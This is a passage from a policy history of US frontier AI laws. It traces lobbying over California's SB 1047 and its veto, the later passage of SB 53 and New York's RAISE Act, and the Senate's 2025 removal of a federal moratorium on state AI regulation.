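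There is strong evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the bill. The committee acted 23 days after the letter, the amended text matches many of the changes Anthropic requested, and Wiener said publicly that he had taken the company's concerns into account. However, others may have made some of the same requests. Open-source developers also disliked the earlier rule on further training, and Wiener needed votes in the Assembly, so he might have softened the penalties anyway.

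Anthropic's support was lukewarm. In a second letter on 21 August, this time to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between the original and its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He also blamed the bill's supporters for underestimating, until very late in the process, the damage that unnecessary rules could do. Wiener had conceded a good deal and still could not tell the governor that a leading developer firmly supported the bill.

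The changes did not win over the critics either. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said they were more about "optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

### How the opposition formed

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, opposed the bill early, arguing that it would hurt small companies and open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Meta had the most direct interest in the bill's effect on open-source AI. It had released Llama 3 in April, and people had downloaded it 20 million times by August. SB 1047 might have held a developer responsible for the consequences of releasing its weights, even though it could not withdraw them or control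 what others did with them.

Meta's approach to lobbying was the opposite of Anthropic's. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix". A company with this view has little reason to propose amendments, since each one makes the bill easier to pass. Google also wrote against the bill. OpenAI opposed it on 21 August, arguing that Congress should regulate national security risks. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, did not oppose it.

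The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who published an article against the bill in Fortune on 6 August. The next day a senior Democrat on the House Science Committee wrote to Wiener, supporting some provisions but expressing reservations about others. On 15 August, while the appropriations committee was amending the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill a day later. In another letter on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the way the bill worked. Members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills, and Wiener was a state senator from their own party.

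### Whether the arguments came from one source

Some of the bill's supporters believe that Andreessen Horowitz developed these objections, Li repeated them, members of Congress took them from Li, and Pelosi followed.

The order of events is consistent with this. There was also a financial link, since Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's start-up, World Labs. Stronger evidence is that opponents kept repeating the same mistake. They said the bill would require a "kill switch" in openly released models, although the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, as successive amendments made clearer. Two people who worry about open-source AI can easily reach the same argument separately, but they are less likely to misread the same clause in the same way. However, a phrase like "full shutdown" does make that misreading more likely.

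Other evidence suggests that the opposition had several sources. The August letter to Wiener drew on some independent research, citing a federal agency's report on open models and a news story about Meta withholding a model from the EU. Meta already understood its own interest in Llama. Even Anthropic, which wanted a version of the bill to pass, warned in July that an unpredictable regulator might harm start-ups. Many founders of small companies were sincerely worried too. Andreessen Horowitz probably did a lot to spread the open-source argument, but it is unlikely to have led Google or OpenAI to oppose the bill.

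Supporters had a separate explanation for Pelosi's opposition: her daughter might compete with Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. This may have been a motive, but it does not explain where her arguments came from or why seven or eight colleagues held similar views.

### A month for one person's decision

After the Senate voted on 29 August, Newsom had until 30 September to sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. The bill formally reached him on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Like the last month of talks on the EU's AI Act, this was a routine political window.

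A governor's signature is a veto point, a stage at which one person can stop a measure. By then the text was final, so Wiener and the sponsors could no longer trade amendments for support. Their majorities could help only if they were large enough to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

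Wiener could bargain with Anthropic because the company listed what it wanted, but Newsom gave him no such list. In August a spokesperson said only that the governor would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him. If Newsom's staff made requests in private, Wiener never mentioned them publicly.

The opponents had no alternative bill, but their task was simpler because they only needed Newsom to reject this one. The eight members of Congress wrote to him early, two weeks before the legislature finished, when Wiener still had to win the Assembly. Supporters appealed to Newsom too. Scientists' warnings had helped with legislators, but the opponents did better with the governor partly because he also had to consider the state's largest industry and some of the most senior members of his party.

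### Why Newsom said no

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models based on their size. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and would hold a large one to strict standards even for the most basic tasks, whether or not it made important decisions or handled sensitive data.

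The first objection is accurate about the bill's text. The state agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. The EU had dealt with this problem by letting its AI Office designate models below the EU's threshold. The second objection resembles the French, German and Italian argument that risk comes from how a model is applied. It is weak for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so regardless of where a company first deployed it.

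Few of the bill's supporters believed that Newsom vetoed it because it covered only large models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that a bill that also covered small models would have met even more resistance, and that a few weeks earlier Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. He suggested that the veto was instead due to concern for innovation, successful lobbying, or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Another critic he quoted noted that Newsom could have told Wiener at any stage that the bill did not go far enough.

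Concern for the industry is the best-supported explanation for the veto, because Newsom expressed it himself, both in his September remark and in his veto message. He began the message by claiming that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. This concern is compatible with a sincere dislike of size thresholds, and it would also explain why he vetoed the bill instead of signing it and asking for a later amendment to cover smaller models.

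The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is moderate. Powerful companies and politicians asked for a veto, and Newsom's emphasis on uses over models was close to the industry's argument. On the day of the veto he also announced that Li would help lead the state's work on AI safeguards, together with the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. But he rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in addressing national security risks, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone. None of this shows which opponent mattered most, or whether Newsom would have signed the bill without their opposition.

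The theory that Newsom vetoed the bill because of his national ambitions rests almost entirely on inference. He was widely expected to run for president, and Pelosi's statement gave him a reason to avoid a quarrel within his party. These facts make the theory plausible, but they would also be consistent with signing the bill, since a politician with national plans might have wanted to sign the country's first law of this kind.

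Newsom's later conduct counts against his stated reason for the veto. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before it, which suggests he did prefer rules about particular uses. But in 2025 he also signed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor bill, which followed recommendations from the experts he had convened and again covered models based on their training compute. He evidently accepted a size threshold when the duties attached to it were lighter.

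SB 1047 also helped provoke the attempt in Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws.

| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 29 August 2024 (final passage); 7 February 2024 if counted from introduction |
| Closed | 29 September 2024 (veto), after 31 days |
| Lead times, Wiener and the sponsors | Text: over eleven months for the outline, nearly seven months for the full bill; people: at least 17 months; relationship with the governor: unknown |
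| Lead times, Anthropic | Text: 37 days (list of amendments); people: over a year; relationship with the governor: at least eight days (letter) |
| Lead times, opponents | Text: none; people: several months for Andreessen Horowitz; relationship with the governor: at least 14 days (letter from members of Congress), probably years |
| Reaction times | Members of Congress and Anthropic had written to Newsom before the window opened; later private approaches have no public dates |
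| Who changed the result | Newsom: the veto (certain). Anthropic: most of the August amendments (strong evidence). Opponents as a group: the veto (moderate evidence). Any single opponent: the veto (weak evidence) |
| What survives today | Nothing in force from the bill itself; published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute returned in SB 53 |

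## Frontier AI laws in California and New York after the veto, 2025

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Scott Wiener. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. Both laws apply to developers of the most powerful models, and SB 53 requires much less of them than SB 1047 would have.

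### The governor's expert group

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three scholars for advice on regulating AI: Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of the bill; Tino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Their group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished the final version on 17 June, 261 days after the veto.

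Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. Their main concern was that governments and the public know too little about what AI companies do. They cited an index of major developers' openness, in which the average score was 31% for information about reducing risks and 15% for information about the effects of models in use. As a warning, they described how tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in private while encouraging doubt in public. They recommended an approach of "trust but verify":

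- Developers should disclose how they manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release.
- Outside researchers should be able to look for dangers without the threat of legal action.
- Whistleblower protection might cover serious risks that break no law.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents and users should be able to, starting with a narrow definition of an incident.
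- Legal thresholds should be easy to update and should not rely on training compute alone. Ordinary measures of company size are usually a poor choice too.

The group did not recommend for or against making developers liable for harm, which had been central to SB 1047.

Newsom had asked in his veto message for rules based on evidence. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy provided some evidence, citing a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists and OpenAI's own warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It also urged legislators to act soon, because "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

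### A bill already in progress

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the early bill as largely a whistleblower measure, which disappointed some AI safety advocates. The bill also revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May.

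On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill. Encode AI (2025) presented them as putting the report's recommendations into law. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 along with the Secure AI Project.

Wiener could react this quickly because the March draft had given him nearly four months to prepare and SB 53 was already halfway through the legislature. California legislators have to introduce new bills by late February, so without SB 53 he would have had to take over another bill or wait until 2026.

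The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill at a hearing on 16 July. Its amendments included annual outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). The amendments also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

Wiener then cut the bill back on 5 September, a week before the end of the session. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill that the Senate had passed unanimously in May was much narrower.

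### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 before September | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Published plan and required precautions; no release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Published plan, with no required precautions | The same, with less detail |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; any theft of model weights | The same deadlines; theft of weights only if it causes death or injury |
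| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors' staff | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing serious risks |
| Liability and penalties | Damages, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | No liability for harm; penalties of up to $10 million | No liability for harm; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
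| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires the larger developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect the weights and how they use outside testers. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, but a company must follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about it. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

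The one new duty requires the larger developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 sets the damage threshold for a catastrophe at over $1 billion, up from the $500 million that SB 1047 had set for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. But the September amendments lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

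### What came from the report

The bill's sponsors matched its provisions to the report point by point in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). They had an interest in showing a match, but the report does include the duties to publish risk assessments and disclose security practices, as well as the combination of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. Wiener also followed the report's advice to protect people who report dangers that break no law.

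The legislature copied some of the report's sentences into the law's opening findings. One sentence in the report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". The law repeats the sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations, which fits the September decision to drop the audits. The law also omits the report's proposed legal protection for outside researchers.

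Another likely source of SB 53's central duty is Anthropic's July 2024 letter. As the letter proposed, the law lets developers choose their own precautions and requires them to publish these truthfully, but it omits the liability that Anthropic had wanted to attach. The state's experts had therefore endorsed something close to what a leading developer had already suggested, although several companies were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks by 2025.

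Wiener had dropped liability by July. MultiState notes that he ended one message announcing the amendments with "No liability". Since the report contained no recommendation on liability, he was probably responding to the veto and to the companies' objections the year before.

### What came from the September negotiations

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill by September "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, he removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. From 2027 the state's technology department will instead recommend updates, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. This falls short of the report's advice that thresholds should adapt quickly.

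It is harder to establish who asked for each change. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener said he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". KQED (2025) linked to a Politico report that OpenAI and others had apparently given input. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which had sent objections on 12 July, welcomed the amendments but remained opposed. They still wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and no special whistleblower rules for AI.

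Companies did not simply get their way on the revenue threshold. The same three associations opposed having one at all, quoting the report's warning that small companies can build dangerous models. Wiener nevertheless raised it from $100 million to $500 million, presumably to reassure start-ups and their investors. The report did allow that such a threshold might be appropriate where the aim is to shield young companies.

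Newsom's staff helped shape the text in negotiations before the legislature voted on it, which was probably the most important difference from 2024.

### Where the companies stood

On 8 September, three days after the amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047 had been too rigid and that he thought SB 53 could go even further. The endorsement came too late to affect the text, though the company may have pressed for changes privately. But it allowed Newsom to sign a bill with clear support from a company it would regulate. Anthropic had not quite given SB 1047 that support in 2024.

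OpenAI neither endorsed nor opposed SB 53 by name. The TechCrunch report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* describes a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies". The September text partly met this concern. For incident reports only, it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least about as strict. According to a news summary by AllMind, Meta described the bill as a "step in that direction".

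The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would waste resources planning for speculative dangers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed it.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Wiener was still waiting for the expert report. The Assembly committee's comparison of the bill with SB 53 shows that New York's was stricter. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and contractors would have had whistleblower protection. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require a public report with each new model.

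Technology companies lobbied Hochul to weaken the bill, and she then proposed replacing it with California's wording. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), her proposal would have completely rewritten the bill, but legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in.

By custom, a New York governor can ask for changes after a bill has passed and sign the original text in return for legislators' promise to adopt the changes in their next session. Newsom had no comparable option with SB 1047 in California. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reports that Hochul signed the act under such an agreement on 19 December. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted in January 2026 that the enacted law did not yet include the agreed changes.

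Hochul modeled the basic structure of the agreed law on California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services to monitor AI developers. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The text Hochul used was not finished when the legislature passed the RAISE Act. Wiener added most of it to California's bill in July and finished it in September, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision, so she did not need a draft of her own.

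There is moderate evidence that lobbying explains Hochul's proposal. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. But Hochul also had another reason to copy California. She praised the law for creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and companies had long complained about following different rules in each state. Federal pressure may also have made a common standard more appealing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days earlier.

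### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes, was running for Congress in Manhattan while Hochul considered the bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named Bores as its first target. The fund had started that summer with more than $100 million.

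The legislature had already passed the bill, so the campaign could affect it only through Hochul, and no public evidence connects the campaign to the terms she set for the bill. It was more likely to influence legislators elsewhere, who could now expect a well-funded opponent if they proposed a similar law. Unlike a request for amendments, such a campaign makes sponsoring the next bill politically riskier.

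### How much the sponsors gave up

Supporters of SB 53 argued that even modest legal duties would change companies' incentives. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It warned that without a law, competition might lead them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*.

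San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* was much harsher. It criticised the lower fines, the loss of audits and the narrower reporting rules, and reported that in a November interview Wiener could not recall key details of the late changes. It also said the law had been weakened by letting companies redact trade secrets, but the July version already allowed such redactions.

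The criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protection is largely fair. The new rights cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents, so they might not protect an engineer on another team who notices a danger. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, but that leaves a gap for dangers that break no law, where the expert group had suggested wider protection.

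The loss of audits is more serious. A company writes its own framework, can change it if it publishes a reason within 30 days, and is punished for breaking it only if the attorney general finds out and sues. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

SB 1047 would have required stronger precautions, but the veto kept it from becoming law. Wiener then gave up its provisions on liability, compulsory precautions and audits in exchange for a law that makes the largest developers keep their published promises. It is uncertain whether he could have kept the audits, since neither Newsom nor the companies publicly made removing them a condition.

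The New York sponsors accepted a much lower maximum penalty but kept the shorter deadline and gained a dedicated office. They had more bargaining power than Wiener had in 2024 because Hochul wanted an amended law and needed their votes to pass it.

### The two laws in late 2026

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The public can read companies' frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

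The technology department's first recommendations on the thresholds are also due by 1 January 2027, as is the plan for CalCompute if the legislature has provided the money. New York's law takes effect on the same day, so developers do not yet have to comply with it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 June 2025 (expert report); 13 September if counted from final passage | June 2025 (passage by the legislature) |
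| Closed | 29 September 2025 (signature), after 104 days | 19 December 2025 (signature), after about six months |
| Lead times, sponsors | Text: over 16 months, from SB 1047; people: at least 27 months; relationship with the governor's office: unknown | Text: complete when the window opened; people and relationship: unknown |
| Lead times, others | Anthropic's text: nearly 11 months, from its 2024 letter | Hochul's text: none, as California finished it in September |
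| Reaction times | Wiener: 22 days (amendments); trade associations: 25 days (objections); Anthropic: 83 days (endorsement) | Hochul: unknown; Leading the Future: about five months |
| Who changed the result | Expert group: transparency and incident reporting (strong evidence). Opponents and the administration together: the September cuts (strong evidence). Any single company: those cuts (weak evidence) | Hochul: the rewrite (strong evidence). Legislators: the stricter additions (strong evidence). Technology companies: Hochul's proposal (moderate evidence) |
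| What survives today | The whole law, with CalCompute dependent on funding | The law, with effect from 1 January 2027 |

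## The attempt to block state AI laws through the US budget bill, 2025

Early on 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. In May, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on such regulation, with support from senior White House officials and much of the technology industry. If the House version had become law, California and New York could not have enforced the frontier AI laws that their governors signed later that year.

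### Preemption and the budget process

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. When Congress preempted state food label laws in 1990, for example, it set a national rule.

The closest precedent for a ban without a replacement was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that Congress passed it as part of a much larger package and later made it permanent. But the act covered only one kind of tax, so it was far narrower than a pause on regulating a whole technology.

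The 2025 budget bill, called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. Republicans used budget reconciliation, a fast procedure for changing taxes and spending. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a reconciliation bill has a fixed limit on debate and needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so reconciliation was their best chance to pass something Democrats opposed.

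Senators have long tried to use reconciliation for other purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), Senator Robert Byrd complained in 1985 that one such bill contained 122 unrelated items. The Senate then adopted the Byrd rule, which sets six tests for excluding "extraneous" material. Under the two that mattered here, a provision fails if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy. However, a provision can pass the first of these tests if it is a necessary condition for how the government spends money, such as an eligibility rule for a grant.

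The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reviews a bill's provisions before they reach the floor. Keeping a provision that breaks the Byrd rule, which limits budget bills to budget matters, takes 60 votes. The House has no such rule, so it could pass a ban that was likely to fail in the Senate.

### From a think tank's proposal to the House bill

The idea of a pause on AI regulation appears to come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank funded in part by Google and Amazon. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on the institute's website on 29 May 2024 and presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later. His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024), called for pausing new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes, and for overriding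 state rules that conflicted with national policy.

In December 2024 a House task force on AI raised preemption of state laws together with a strong federal standard, according to Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which opposed the ban. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican co-chair, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". He later became one of the main supporters of the ban, which would have preempted state laws without setting a federal standard.

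In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the ban, compared replies from the tech industry. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked for some form of federal preemption of state laws. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework, though OpenAI's would have been voluntary. The trade association TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Amazon complained about differing state rules but did not explicitly ask Congress to override them. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption.

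On 3 April Thierer sent his proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had asked how state AI laws affected American leadership. In the submission, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) preferred permanent preemption but doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework, a problem that a moratorium would avoid.

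The committee released its text 38 days later, on the night of Sunday 11 May. The text prohibited states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The committee placed the ban in a section about upgrading the Commerce Department's computer systems, which gave it a thin connection to the budget. The House passed the whole bill later that month by a single vote.

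Thierer had promoted the idea for almost a year and presented it to the right committee, which is moderate evidence that he influenced the House. But he did not write the provision, as he told an interviewer quoted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The House text also paused only state and local rules, while he had proposed pausing new federal ones too.

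### The argument about a patchwork of laws

Supporters mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. Thierer counted more than 900 AI bills introduced across the country in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Supporters said that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford to follow different rules in each state. Thierer also cited Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a major AI law in 2024 while asking Congress to replace such laws with a national approach.

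Opponents replied that state laws differed but did not contradict each other. When Obsolete asked for examples of state laws that a company could not obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the ban, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions are a nuisance for a company's lawyers, but the company can usually solve the problem by following the strictest rule.

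The cost of compliance is a good reason to set a national standard but a much weaker reason to go ten years without one, especially since most state bills never become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds".

### How Cruz tied the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had to get the ban past the Byrd rule. On 5 June his committee released a version that required states to stop regulating AI for ten years if they wanted access to $500 million in new funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas.

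Even some Republicans who dealt with the bill, including Senator John Cornyn and Vice President J.D. Vance, expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision. But on Saturday 21 June, the parliamentarian found that it complied. Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete that he was shocked and that the ruling had surprised senators too.

The condition that got the ban past the parliamentarian also gave opponents a new argument. Cruz's wording might have allowed the Commerce Department to take back a state's share of the about $42.5 billion already in the programme, as well as the new money. Axios reported that groups quickly mobilised around this risk, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. On 26 June she reopened her decision, and Cruz's side revised the text so that a state risked its share of the older money only if it accepted some of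 the new money.

Linking the ban to broadband funding also put more pressure on Republican states than on Democratic ones. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the programme, but the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's. A rural state would have found it hard to refuse, while New York could have turned it down and kept its AI laws. Some supporters of the ban wanted to restrain California and New York, but those were the states that could most easily refuse the money.

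| Version | Length | How it would have bound the states |
|---|---|---|
| House, 11 May | Ten years | Direct ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| Senate Commerce Committee, 5 June | Ten years | Condition on $500 million of new broadband money, and possibly on the existing $42.5 billion |
| Revised text, 26 June | Ten years | Condition on the new money; accepting any of it also put a state's older share at risk |
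| Cruz and Blackburn, 29 June | Five years | Similar condition, with exemptions for some laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses |

### The compromise and its collapse

With all 47 Democrats and their allies against the ban, opponents needed

51 − 47 = 4 Republicans

to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to take it out. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns. Opponents were close to a majority by 26 June, but they feared that Thune would restore the ban in a final amendment containing many of the party's priorities.

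Blackburn was the most outspoken Republican opponent in the Senate, so Cruz negotiated with her. Over the weekend they agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's safety online, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn had worked for years on a federal bill to protect children online, and her state, Tennessee, had AI laws protecting children and artists.

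But the exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published a summary of the changes, and Obsolete concluded from it that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws it was supposed to exempt. Child-safety and artists' advocates could now tell Blackburn that Tennessee might lose its own laws under the compromise.

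On Monday 30 June, about a day after the agreement, Blackburn withdrew from it. She joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, who were already working to remove the whole provision. The Republican Susan Collins also sponsored their amendment. The Senate was holding a "vote-a-rama", a 27-hour series of votes on amendments, so the four senators did not have to wait for a committee or a place on the calendar. According to the floor log of the U.S. Senate (2025), Cruz spoke at 4:04 on Tuesday morning, voting began at 4:09, and the clerk had the result at 4:24. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the ban.

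The 99–1 vote overstates how unpopular the ban had been. A day earlier, a deal that satisfied one or two Republicans might have saved it. Once it was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it in a recorded vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it after withdrawing the compromise. The Senate passed the rest of the bill at 12:02 that afternoon, with Vance breaking a tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

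### Who had influence in the last two days

Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on the show of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following among the president's supporters, and urged the audience to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. According to the Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast as *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Davis said that Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, were putting significant pressure on Trump to back the ban.

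Trump stayed neutral in public, which fits Davis's account, but he might have done so anyway because he needed nearly every Republican vote for the rest of the bill. The phone calls probably had some effect on senators, though nobody has published a count of the calls or named a senator who changed sides because of them.

State officials gave Republicans another reason to vote against the ban. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had warned that it would cancel laws against deepfakes, automated scam calls and rent-setting algorithms. A majority of Republican governors signed a letter opposing the ban, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Because of these letters, Republican senators could oppose the White House's AI advisers while agreeing with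 Republican leaders in their own state.

Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators, and labour unions called for the ban's removal. Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, had organised more than 140 civil society groups against it. This broad coalition helped keep the Democrats united but had little direct influence over the Republicans whose votes were in doubt.

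Most of the useful networks were older than the ban. Bannon already had his audience, Davis could reach Trump, and governors and attorneys general had direct contact with their states' senators. Blackburn's ties to child-safety groups came from her earlier legislation. Van Beek had worked on Thune's 2004 campaign, although there is no sign that this changed Thune's behaviour. The Demand Progress coalition and the alliance between Blackburn and the Democrats on the amendment were new and temporary, but opponents formed them quickly because the people involved already had organisations, contacts and reasons to distrust the technology industry.

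The evidence for Blackburn's role is strong, since her withdrawal ended the compromise and her amendment removed the ban. The evidence that child-safety and artists' groups persuaded her is moderate. Their objection matched a flaw in the text, and Axios later reported that her main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her work on children's safety. But she had wanted to remove the ban before the compromise, so the groups may only have confirmed her existing doubts.

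Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her change of mind had also "frozen whatever momentum was left" for her children's safety bill, because colleagues had seen her abandon an agreement with the chair of the committee that handles such bills.

### Why the ban got so far

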